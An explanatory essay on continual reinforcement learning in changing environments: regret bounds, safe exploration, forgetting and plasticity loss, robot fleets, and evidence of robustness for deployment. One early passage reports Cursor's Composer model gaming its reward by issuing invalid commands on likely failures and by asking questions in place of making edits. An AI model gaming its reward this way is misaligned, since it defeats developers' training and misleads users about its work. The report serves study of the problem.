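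Another objection is that broad training can prepare a fixed policy for most conditions. Behdin and colleagues reply that such training is a good starting point but covers only the dynamics that appeared in it. They are right about that limit, but a policy with fixed settings can still change its behaviour when its inputs change, as Loon's balloon controller did when it measured a new wind. A frozen value function that received the current numbers of drivers and requests might have handled much of New Year's Eve in Miami.

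Rewards can also arrive late, go missing or be wrong. Behdin and colleagues reply that a system can learn from changes in estimated value while it waits for a delayed reward. They concede that a system can't learn without any reward, and limit their claim to reliable signals. They add that many companies have such signals, such as revenue or accepted suggestions, and still freeze their policies.

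Cursor's later experience suggests that few signals are that reliable. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company extended its method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. At first, the training process discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, such as a faulty request to read a file. Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

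Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and corrected the reward. They argue that real users expose such exploits better than a simulator does. That seems plausible for software whose users complain within the hour, but a sepsis alarm could learn to exploit its reward and continue for weeks before anyone had the diagnoses needed to notice.

Finally, a fixed policy may be safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either becomes unsafe as the world changes or needs people to intervene, which has its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. But a bad update can make a continual learner fail even when the environment hasn't changed, a risk that a tested fixed policy avoids. Cursor reduces this risk by testing every new version of Composer. New versions appear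 as often as every five hours, and each is in effect a fixed policy until the next one replaces it.

### What regret bounds promise

Theory offers another way to judge a continual learner. Dynamic regret compares its rewards with those of the best policy at each moment:

dynamic regret = Σₜ ( *ρ*ₜ − E[*r*ₜ] )

where *r*ₜ is the reward the learner receives at step *t*, and *ρ*ₜ is the best long-run average reward possible if the environment stayed as it is at that step.

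*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) bounds this regret in terms of the total amount of change, *B*. *B* is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any average reward and the largest change in any set of transition probabilities. If the flood probability in the earlier dam example rises from 0.05 to 0.15, that adds 0.2 to *B*, because the chance of a flood rises by 0.1 and the chance of no flood falls by 0.1.

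Their algorithm estimates the environment from a window of recent steps. It then acts as if the most favourable environment compatible with those estimates were the true one, which makes it try actions whose results are uncertain. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its regret after *T* steps is at most

*D* × *S*^(2/3) × *A*^(1/2) × *B*^(1/4) × *T*^(3/4)

*S* is the number of states and *A* is the number of actions. *D* is the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect.

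Dividing by *T* gives a bound on the average loss per step that is proportional to (*B*/*T*)^(1/4). If the environment changes a little and then settles, this bound falls towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many steps. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, *B* grows in proportion to *T* and the bound never falls.

The bound is also very loose for practical problems. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound on the average loss is uninformative until it drops below 1. For a small problem with 100 states, 10 actions, *D* = 10 and a total change of 1, this takes about 215 billion steps, ignoring the constants and logarithms. At one decision per second, that is some 6,800 years. Real learners often do much better than such a worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

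Exploration can do more harm than the theory accounts for. Cheung and colleagues assume that the learner can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails in medical treatment, because a patient who dies can't return to an earlier state. They also assume that the environment changes independently of the policy. That doesn't hold when Lyft models each driver separately, because the same matching policy moves all the other drivers, who are part of that driver's environment.

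Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more modest standard. They judge a learner by whether it could have earned more by changing its policy in some systematic way, starting from the situations it actually reached. This requires few assumptions about the environment, but they acknowledge that it can't reliably rank two learners, because each reaches different situations. A learner that had sent all its drivers to a suburb with few requests could still score well by making the best of them.

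### Safe learning in a live computer system

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for learning in live systems while limiting the damage from exploration. One of its test problems is a service that spreads requests over several servers. If a server takes too long, the service can send a copy of the request to another server and use whichever answer comes first. Copying sooner helps when a server is slow but adds load, so the best waiting time depends on the traffic.

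Every half second, the learner picks one of six waiting times or decides not to copy requests at all. The framework controls how it learns:

1. A detector tracks features that engineers have chosen, here the rate and size of incoming jobs, and uses them to recognise the type of traffic.
2. When a new type appears, the learner explores for a limited period. It doesn't explore again when that type returns.
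3. The learner keeps a separate policy for each type, so new learning doesn't overwrite what it knew.
4. A safety monitor stops all copying when any queue exceeds 50 jobs, and returns control once every queue is below 3.

Hamadanian and colleagues tested the framework on simulated servers, using traffic recorded from a company's cluster. They measured the delay that 95 per cent of requests stay below. On traffic that changed gradually over a day, the framework did 22 per cent better on average than a single policy that kept learning with the same safety monitor. A general-purpose method for detecting change did poorly because real traffic was too noisy and irregular.

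The framework relies on engineers to choose the features, the safety limits and the default action. Behdin and colleagues want to reduce this kind of dependence on human knowledge, but here that knowledge made learning safer and more effective. Like a hospital's tests on inputs, the detector misses changes that don't affect its chosen features. If servers started to fail more often, for example, the learner would not explore again.

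## Damaged robots and drifting sensors: what adaptation costs

When a learning controller that distributes requests among servers chooses the wrong server, some requests arrive late. A robot that tries new movements after losing a leg may fall over or hit someone. As it learns to walk without the leg, it may also lose the ability to walk with it. Researchers have mostly measured these problems in simulation, where they can damage and repair a machine as often as they like.

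### Robots that lose and regain limbs

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such tests. In the first, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah earns a reward for running fast but should stay below 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses its front or back leg, or gets the missing leg back. In the second, a four-legged robot called Ant goes through the same sequence but loses two legs at a time, and its limit is 2.6 metres per second. In the third, a robot arm learns to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then is given all three tasks again. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the test measures unsafe behaviour at each step by the mug's tilt in degrees.

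The team compared eight methods, all of which keep learning throughout. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, does not account for the limits or the past. The other seven methods extend PPO or a closely related algorithm.

| Method | Designed to protect | HalfCheetah reward | Forgetting | Speeding cost | Arm success | Mug cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Neither | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
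| CPO | Safety | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | Safety | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | Safety | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | Old skills | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | Old skills | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – |
| Safe EWC | Both | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | Both | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

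The forgetting column shows what share of its reward gain from learning a method had lost when a condition came back in HalfCheetah. Experience replay ran out of memory on the arm.

Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to both stay safe and retain old skills. CPO is the clearest example. It cut speeding by 93 per cent compared with PPO but lost 59 per cent of its gains between visits. PPO+EWC had the opposite problem, speeding nearly as much as PPO.

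The conflict looks weaker in the other rows. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID also reduced speeding by about 90%, and they forgot roughly as much as PPO. PPO+EWC, which is designed to prevent forgetting, also forgot as much as PPO. On HalfCheetah, safety lowered the reward more consistently than it increased forgetting, as expected when the reward is for speed and the rule is a speed limit. A robot that runs badly also stays under the limit, which explains why there was little speeding with experience replay.

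On the arm, most methods that kept the mug's cost low hardly learned the tasks. An arm that never reaches for the button rarely knocks anything over, and it has few skills to forget. The costs are also very noisy. The standard deviation of PPO's cost was more than twice its average, and each method had only five runs, so the exact ranking by cost is unreliable.

In the arm test, however, CPO's violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same. They jumped again when the button task came back later, and the averages hide both jumps. CPO had apparently learned to avoid the mug as part of a particular task and had to learn it again for the next one.

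### Protecting the weights that mattered

The EWC in three of these names stands for elastic weight consolidation, which makes it expensive to change the parts of a network that mattered before. While the network learns a new condition, training minimises

loss on the new condition + Σ (*λ*/2) *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)²

Here *θ*ᵢ is a weight in the network, *θ*ᵢ\* is its value at the end of an earlier condition, and *λ* is the strength of the protection. The weight's importance, *F*ᵢ, is large if small changes to the weight would have strongly altered the probabilities of the robot's earlier actions. With *λ* = 2, moving a weight of importance 8 by 0.5 adds 2 to the loss, while moving a weight of importance 0.1 by the same amount adds 0.025. Training therefore mostly changes the weights that had the least effect on the robot's earlier actions.

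This formula doesn't include safety, so the team tried two additions. One, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Ignoring a small penalty for effort, HalfCheetah's reward is about 3 per step at 3 metres per second, but 4 − 5 = −1 at 4 metres per second. Safe EWC worked well for both running robots. Ant's speeding cost fell to 312, compared with 801 for the best safety method, at about the same reward.

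The same penalty was probably too harsh for the arm. A mug lying on its side is tilted 90 degrees, which takes 450 off the reward at every remaining step. Safe EWC avoided the jumps in violations at task changes, but it completed only 14 per cent of the tasks, while CPO completed 85 per cent.

CF-EWC keeps the reward unchanged and modifies the importance *F*ᵢ. It weights each past action by 1/(*c* + 1), where *c* is the action's cost, so it protects safe behaviour more strongly than unsafe behaviour. This did not prevent violations. In the running tests *c* is either 0 or 1, so an action that broke the limit still counts half as much as a safe one. More fundamentally, protecting old safe behaviour does not discourage new violations while the reward still favours speed.

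The team also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Every figure they report for this version is identical to that of PPO+EWC, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. A likely reason is that the recorded costs are fixed numbers that don't depend on the weights, so adding them to the loss doesn't change how the weights are updated. The team suggests instead that the penalty was too weak.

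### Sudden damage and average safety

The tests make adaptation easier than it would be in many real machines. The changes are abrupt, and their timing is available to the learner. EWC needs this information to save the old weights at the right time. If the learner can also identify which leg is missing, it could keep a separate policy for each condition, like the learner that handled server traffic. But the robot would then lose the benefit of shared learning, which helped Ant a good deal. Most methods got better at running with missing legs by building on what they had learned with all the legs in place.

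The safety limits in these tests also apply only on average. A limit of 10 violations per run allows 99 runs with none and one with 1,000. This may be acceptable for a robot that sometimes runs too fast, but not for one that works next to people. Coursey and colleagues leave open the problem of how to enforce rules that a learner must never break. They also note that an ordinary safe method that keeps learning may be enough when conditions change gradually.

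### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024) use a small example to show where forgetting comes from. They trained an agent to cross a grid of nine squares, and each step lowered its score by 1. The shortest route goes through the centre and scores −3. When a trap appears in the centre, the best route is a detour that scores −5. The agent could always see whether the trap was there.

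A neural network agent learned the short route across a grid, then a detour around a trap. When the trap disappeared after 12,000 rounds of training, the agent kept taking the detour for about 2,000 more before it relearned the short route. A version that stored its choices in a table didn't have this problem, because it kept separate rows for the grid with and without the trap. A neural network uses the same weights for both situations, so training on one changes its behaviour in the other, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

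Here the agent lost only two points per crossing as a result. The reverse order would be worse, because an agent that has forgotten the trap would walk into it. The harm from forgetting therefore depends on what the robot forgets. Rare dangers are the easiest to forget because recent experience includes no reminders of them.

Hamadanian and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to mark when conditions change. The learner keeps a sample of old experiences and picks out those whose conditions differ clearly from the present ones. Each update must leave the policy's behaviour in those old situations almost unchanged. In the grid, this agent took the short route again almost as soon as the trap had gone. Judging whether two situations differ is also easier than pinpointing when a change happened. On one smoothly varying signal, a slightly more sensitive change detector reported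 34 changes, none of which looked meaningful. But the remedy works only if the agent can observe the conditions. If the trap were hidden, both grids would look the same, and the agent couldn't tell which old experiences came from different conditions.

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found severe losses in networks that learned thousands of image recognition tasks one after another. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same problem in DQN and Rainbow, two reinforcement learning algorithms. Replacing the function that each neuron applies to its input reduced the loss of plasticity, but the agents still couldn't make good use of past experience.

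PPO belongs to a different family, the on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh experience. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that plasticity loss is widespread in this family too when conditions change. Several remedies from other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy. Only a group of methods they call "regenerative" helped consistently.

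When an old condition returns, a robot that has forgotten it has to relearn it, with the violations that learning involves. If the robot has also lost plasticity, it may not be able to. Protection against forgetting can make the loss of plasticity worse. In the version of EWC that Coursey's team used, each completed condition adds another penalty, so after many repairs and breakdowns little of the network remains free to change. A frozen policy has neither problem because it never learns anything new, but it stays bad at whatever its training left out.

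### A joint that only gets rustier

Behdin and colleagues use a rusting pendulum to test gradual change. A motor has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while friction in the joint grows, slowly at first and then faster. One learner keeps updating for 250,000 steps without a restart. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copy its policy and run the copy alongside it without further updates.

Without rust, the later copies do as well as the learner, so continued learning brings no benefit once the policy is good. With rust, the copies get worse because they never learned the stronger pushes that a stiff joint needs. The researchers repeated the experiment 30 times and got the same general result.

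The pendulum's joint never becomes smooth again, so forgetting how to handle a smooth joint doesn't hurt the learner. The learner is also a simple linear formula, while the studies of plasticity loss concern deep networks. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of adaptation without testing two of its main drawbacks, forgetting and plasticity loss. The frozen copies are also a fairly weak baseline, because they observe the rod's position and speed but not the friction. A frozen policy with memory could estimate the joint's stiffness by comparing its recent pushes with the resulting movement, then push harder without changing its weights.

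### Correcting a sensor without retraining

Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, use recent movements in this way to correct faulty sensors. Their method, FORL, leaves the policy frozen and corrects its input. The policy learns from records made with accurate sensors. In use, every reading is wrong by a fixed amount that changes from one episode to the next:

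reading = true state + offset

A robot in a maze might have a position sensor that reads two metres too far north today and one metre too far south tomorrow. The robot can't work out the offset from one reading, because any position could produce that reading with some offset. But subtracting one reading from the next cancels the offset, so the robot can still measure its movements. If it moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall.

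FORL combines this evidence with a forecast:

1. A forecasting model called Lag-Llama, which needs no extra training for the task, predicts a range of possible offsets from past ones.
2. For the first few steps, the software subtracts the average forecast from each reading.
3. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, then proposes states that fit the robot's recent actions and movements. Several distant places in a maze may fit equally well.
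4. For each coordinate, the software picks the forecast that lands closest to one of these proposals, and the policy acts on the result.

Suppose the sensor reads 9.0 and the forecast offsets are 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0, so the robot is at 7.5, 7.0 or 6.0. The diffusion model proposes 2.1, 6.1 and 11.0. Each source alone leaves three possible positions, so the software uses both and chooses 6.0, which nearly matches the proposed 6.1.

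Ada's team tested FORL on simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks, with offsets taken from five real time-series datasets. The scores below are averages on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Task | No correction | Forecast subtracted | Forecast plus noise filter | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball, medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Rolling ball, large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
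| Four-legged robot, small maze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

FORL had the best average in every environment, though its lead was small in the kitchen and in one of the mazes. When the robot had no access to its past offsets, the diffusion model alone did about as well as the methods that subtracted a forecast.

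The team also tested a policy trained to withstand noisy readings. In the large maze, it scored 2.8 without correction, no better than an ordinary policy. Like a lasting error in a balloon's wind forecast, a constant offset doesn't average out, so robustness to random noise gives little protection against it. With FORL's corrections, the noise-trained policy scored 71.9 and the ordinary one scored 38.8.

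FORL avoids forgetting because it changes no weights during use, and the robot doesn't need to experiment. But it handles only errors that add a constant to the readings, and it assumes that the robot's body and surroundings work as they did in the recorded data. If HalfCheetah lost a leg, the diffusion model would make wrong estimates from its movements, because the same action would no longer produce the same step. FORL also needs movements to look different from different starting points. On an open plain, where they all look the same, it would have only the forecast to use.

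### Preparing a policy to learn later

Ni and colleagues want developers to build in such adaptability from the start. If a policy will keep improving after deployment, they think training on historical records should produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting point that can retain information from deployment, try uncertain actions and correct its mistakes. The policy may make these corrections using memory alone, by planning ahead, or by updating its weights. They would also test policies over several consecutive episodes, so that the results include both the early losses from exploration and the later gains.

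A robot that can adapt may do better by trying a gait that looks worse on average. Suppose a damaged robot has a safe gait that scores 6 per run. An untried gait has a 30 per cent chance of scoring 10 every time and a 70 per cent chance of scoring nothing, for an average of 3. A policy that must commit to one gait should pick the safe one, which scores 60 over ten runs. A policy that can learn should try the new gait once and then keep whichever is better. It averages 3 on the first run and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 on each of the other nine, for a total of 67.8.

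Now suppose the loss from a failed trial is 100 because the robot falls down the stairs. The experiment is worthwhile only if the robot has at least 62 runs left. If the fall destroys the robot, the experiment is never worthwhile, however long the robot would otherwise have worked. The same reasoning is the main argument for pessimistic methods in medicine. Ni's team accept that caution suits high-stakes uses and that an adaptive policy may need some too, but they object to it as the default for systems that can recover from their mistakes. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much harm a single error does, which a developer can often estimate before choosing a method.

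Their proposal is a position paper without new experiments, and its mathematical version seems to suit gaps in the data better than changes in the environment. That version keeps a set of possible environments that all fit the records and differ only in situations the records don't cover. As experience comes in, the policy gives more weight to the environments that explain it best. But when a robot loses a leg, familiar actions have different results, so the true environment no longer fits the records. If the robot has all its legs in every environment in the set, no amount of experience will lead the policy to the right one. Someone would have to add damaged robots to the set beforehand.

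### Robots that practise together

Real robots that learn during use have mostly done so where mistakes do little harm. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on earlier data and then let 16 two-armed robots improve it together. The eight tasks included restocking grocery shelves and making tea and cocktails, which took three to five minutes per attempt. The robots earned a reward only when they completed a task, and people sometimes stepped in to help. After a few hours of practice, typically, the average success rate reached 95 per cent. Most of the team work for AGIBOT, a robot maker, so this is a developer's test of its own system.

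*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet of up to 96 robots that needed no further demonstrations or corrections once people had trained the initial policy. The robots learn by imitating their own successes. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the attempt ended and searches the successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains more often on what the robots did in those moments. People still have to mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

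Two robots that had contributed no training data then tried each of five tasks 120 times, and succeeded in 93 to 99 per cent of attempts. In a phone-packaging task, failures fell from 25 in 120 attempts to 2. A fault occurred in the 96-robot fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. The other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time.

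These results are good evidence that real robots can learn from their own mistakes and that the improvement carries over to other robots of the same kind. The robots could fail thousands of times because a badly packed phone required little more than a reset. The results are weaker evidence that robots can adapt to lasting changes, such as worn joints or a new phone model that reaches every robot at once.

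A fleet may also forget less than a single robot. If one robot works under bright lights and another in a dim corner, both conditions stay in the shared data. But this depends on what data the software keeps. Wang and colleagues mix the original training data into every stage of learning, while the system with 96 robots keeps only a moving window of recent successes. If no robot encountered a condition for longer than that window, the policy could lose the ability to handle it without any drop in its current success rate. The operator would notice only when the condition came back or someone recreated it for a test.

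## What evidence of robustness should be required

A robot fleet can have a high success rate even after losing a skill, and a dam policy can do well for decades only because the climate stays the same. Operators, insurers and regulators therefore need more than a good record, and can ask for six main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on later years than the training data | The method would have coped with changes that have already happened | Kinds of change that the records don't contain |
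| Stress tests over a stated set of changes | The policy stays above its floor across the set, if the simulator is right | Changes outside the set |
| Comparison with a simple rule | The learned policy is worth its extra complexity | Changes that harm both equally |
| Silent running beside the existing controller | The software handles real, current inputs | How the environment would respond to its actions |
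| Randomised or alternating live trial | The controller beats the old one in actual use | Seasons, rare events and slow effects that the trial missed |
| Monitoring, with limits for withdrawal set in advance | The controller still works, or leaves service soon after it stops working | Damage that happens faster than the monitor can detect it |

The evidence in the table generally gets stronger from top to bottom, because each row involves more of the real system or more of the period that matters. The order isn't strict, because although a three-month live trial is better evidence about ordinary days than any simulation, a stress test may be the only evidence about a flood.

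### Why a random split hides the change

Developers often hold back a random part of their records for testing. The training and test data then come from the same years, so a change over time affects both equally.

Suppose bacterial infections caused 60 per cent of fevers at a hospital in years 1 to 8, and a new virus cut this share to 30 per cent in years 9 and 10. If the number of fevers is the same every year, the share over all ten years is 54 per cent. A model trained on a random part of the records estimates 54 per cent, which matches the held-back records, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If the true share is still 30 per cent in year 11, the model's estimate is 24 points too high. Training on years 1 to 8 and testing on years 9 and 10 would have revealed a 30-point error.

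A random split also puts near-copies of the same data in both the training and test sets. A weather model trained on Monday and Wednesday can do well on Tuesday by interpolating. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping all the data from each patient or storm in one set and leaving a gap between the training and test periods.

Testing a controller on only one later year gives weak evidence, so it is better to test it on several. With ten years of records, a developer can train on years 1 to 5 and test on year 6, then train on years 1 to 6 and test on year 7, and so on through year 10, which gives five tests. The worst year's result matters as much as the average, because it is the best available hint of how much a change in the environment can hurt performance.

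Even five tests give only five chances to observe a change in the environment. Off-policy evaluation of a treatment policy also remains difficult when the test data come from later years, since few of the later patients will have received the treatments it recommends. The AI Clinician's final test used data from other hospitals but largely overlapping years, so it mainly tested robustness to a change of hospital.

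### Tuning on the future

A test on later years loses much of its value if developers also use those years to choose the controller's hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate and how often the learner tries random actions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually run each combination of settings for the learner's whole lifetime and report the best result. Their choice therefore relies on information about every change the learner will meet, which no operator has on the day of release.

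Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stricter procedure:

1. Run each combination of settings for only the first *k* per cent of the planned lifetime.
2. Choose the combination that did best.
3. Start again with those settings and run the whole lifetime without further tuning.

They tried this with two standard algorithms, DQN on the first three tasks below and SAC on the last.

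| Task | What changes | Share used for tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching falling objects, 10 million steps | Two entries in the observation swap places every 10,000 steps | 1% | Performance collapsed after the tuning period |
| Balancing a pole, 10 million steps | Nothing | 1% | Performance collapsed after the tuning period |
| Collecting items on a grid, 1.5 million steps | Some rewards switch between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps | 20% | Better than usual at first, worse over the lifetime |
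| Four-legged robot, 1 million steps | The task switches from walking to running halfway | 1% | Learned to walk quickly, then hardly learned to run |

Short tuning periods favour settings that learn fast. In the catching task, tuning on 1 per cent of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning on the whole lifetime. In the pole task, the briefly tuned learner tried random actions 1 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

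The pole result is the most informative because nothing in that environment changes. The learner failed only because it ran for much longer than its designers had tested it. Some apparent failures to adapt may therefore be failures to keep learning stably over a long run.

Several methods for preserving the ability to learn improved these results, but none was best on every task. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, worked consistently well on the pole task and poorly on the grid task. Keeping the weights close to their starting values worked best on the grid task but made the robot perform worse.

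The later version of this work, *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (Mesbahi et al., 2025), reports that all the algorithms did equally well when tuned over the whole lifetime. The methods designed for continual learning did better only when tuning was limited to part of the lifetime. Lifetime tuning can therefore hide a method's real advantage as well as a weakness.

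An experienced engineer probably wouldn't trust a setting just because it did best in a short trial, and might deliberately choose a slower one, so 1 per cent may be unrealistically little. But the engineer's caution comes from experience with other systems, and the test should show whether it was justified.

The problem also affects systems that classify images or text. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tuned methods on one dataset and tested them on another, using scenarios with the same structure, such as the same number of tasks. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to reach the performance their developers had reported.

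A developer can keep test data from influencing design choices by setting aside the most recent records until every choice is final, then testing on them once. Repeated use makes the test unreliable even if the environment doesn't change. If 20 equally good policies are scored on the same noisy test and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average.

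### Stress tests and simple rules

A stress test exposes the policy to chosen changes in its environment, usually in a simulator. It can include conditions absent from the historical data, such as a flood three times larger than any on record. The developer should state the changes and the minimum acceptable performance before running the test. Otherwise, they may be tempted to drop the conditions in which the policy did badly.

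It also helps to increase each change until the policy falls below its performance floor, so that a buyer can compare that breaking point with the changes that seem plausible. Some tests should combine changes, because a heatwave can bring hot air, a heavy load and a broken chiller on the same afternoon. Ten possible faults have 1,024 combinations, so engineers have to judge which ones to test.

All these results depend on the simulator's accuracy. For example, a stress test in the emulator that produced the failed copy of Fugu would also have been misleading.

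Any of these tests is more informative if the learned policy is compared with a simple rule. Suppose the policy scores 90 in the old conditions and 70 in the new ones, while the rule scores 75 and 72. The policy still meets a required minimum of 60, but the operator would now do better with the rule. The rule has to be a serious competitor, as Trane's was in the cooling trials and the fixed schedule at the Bansagar dam was not. Even with a good rule, the comparison doesn't help find a fault that affects both controllers, such as the failure of a sensor they share.

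### Silent running and live trials

In silent running, the new controller receives live inputs and logs its outputs while the existing controller operates the system. This can reveal late data, missing readings or changed units of measurement before they cause harm.

Running a sepsis alarm silently gives a cleaner measure of its accuracy, because nobody treats patients in response to the alerts. We learn much less from silently running a policy that chooses actions. If the new policy agrees with the old one 95 per cent of the time, they differ only in the other 5 per cent of decisions, and the log contains no outcomes for the new policy's choices in those cases.

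Only a live trial, such as Puffer's randomised trial or Lyft's switchback experiment, can measure the effects of the new controller's own actions. But it measures them only for the period of the trial. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather, so a trial in a cooler season would probably have overestimated its savings. Analysts should also report results by month. If a saving falls from 12 per cent in the first month to 6 per cent in the third, the average of 9 per cent is not a reliable forecast for the fourth. Trials for rare outcomes also have to be long, as Puffer's wide margins of error showed.

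### Deciding in advance when to stop

Monitoring is the only evidence in the table that covers the conditions the controller actually meets after deployment, but it is available only as those conditions occur. Drift tests can warn of a change, but someone also has to decide how the operator will respond. A useful plan specifies what is measured, what limit triggers a response, how long the operator will wait, who can withdraw the controller, and what replaces it.

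Setting the limit before release matters because a team can find an explanation for any single bad month. After spending two years on a controller, the team may blame bad luck or unusual weather. The explanation may be true, but a team that judges each bad month separately can keep finding reasons to keep using the controller.

The plan should also estimate how much harm the controller could do before the operator withdraws it. Suppose a change makes a controller lose $2,000 a day, and the monitor typically needs 35 days to detect it. The operator should expect to lose about $70,000 each time. That may be acceptable for a shopping centre's electricity bill, but if the controller could harm patients, the operator needs a faster monitor or shouldn't use the controller.

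Withdrawing a controller also requires a working replacement. Nurses who have relied on a sepsis alarm for five years may have become slower at spotting sepsis without it. Operators can test the replacement by switching to it on a few ordinary days each year.

### Three divided by the number of trials

A long record without failures is weaker evidence than it appears. Let *p* be the chance of a failure on any day. The chance of *n* clean days in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if the days are independent. The highest *p* that still gives a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

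(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is therefore an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand clean days still allow a rate of 0.3 per cent a day, or about one failure a year.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report by the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

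Such a test would also reject many good cars. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22 per cent chance of a clean record. A larger fleet of 2,500 cars could cover the distance in about six months, but the miles count towards a single limit only if the software stays the same or each new version is no more dangerous than the last.

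The limit also holds only if future days resemble those tested. Suppose dangerous conditions occurred on one day in 100 during the 1,000 clean days, and failures happen only in those conditions. If dangerous conditions later occur on one day in ten, the limit rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent a day, or about 11 failures a year. If the test period contained no dangerous days, it sets no limit on how often the controller would fail on such days.

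The independence of the trials matters just as much. When a power cut stops 800 cars at once, the 800 results amount to little more than one trial of how the fleet handles power cuts. Even ten power cuts without trouble would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in four.

### What no test on old data can settle

The same historical records can be consistent with different futures. In the dam example, the flood records fit a climate that stays as it was and one that shifts next year equally well, so any test on those records gives the same result in both cases. Deciding from the records whether to hold the water therefore requires an assumption about how the future relates to the past.

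Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove a more specific result in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their learner has labelled examples from the old environment but only unlabelled ones from the new environment. A hospital would be in this position if it had temperatures and blood tests from new patients but no diagnoses yet. They consider three assumptions:

- The change is a pure covariate shift.
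- The inputs in the two environments have similar distributions.
- At least one rule among those the learner can choose works well in both environments.

If either of the last two assumptions fails, the others do not guarantee success. Covariate shift, the assumption that each input keeps its old outcome, is therefore weaker than it may seem, because it helps little with inputs that rarely appeared in the old data. Giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs can help a lot in one task and do serious harm in another, even when the available data look the same in both.

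These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible case, but they don't show that adaptation usually fails. They also don't apply once the learner has labelled examples from the new environment, which is one reason fast outcomes, like Fugu's, are valuable.

No test on past data can be sufficient evidence of robustness without an assumption that links past and future. Such assumptions can be reasonable, for example that water will still fill a reservoir according to its geometry, or that a given type of server can produce only so much heat. A developer should state the assumption, give outside evidence for it, and say which measurement would show that it had failed.

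### What the rules ask for

The main technical requirements of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Under the Act, backup and fail-safe plans are ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs and address any such feedback loops.

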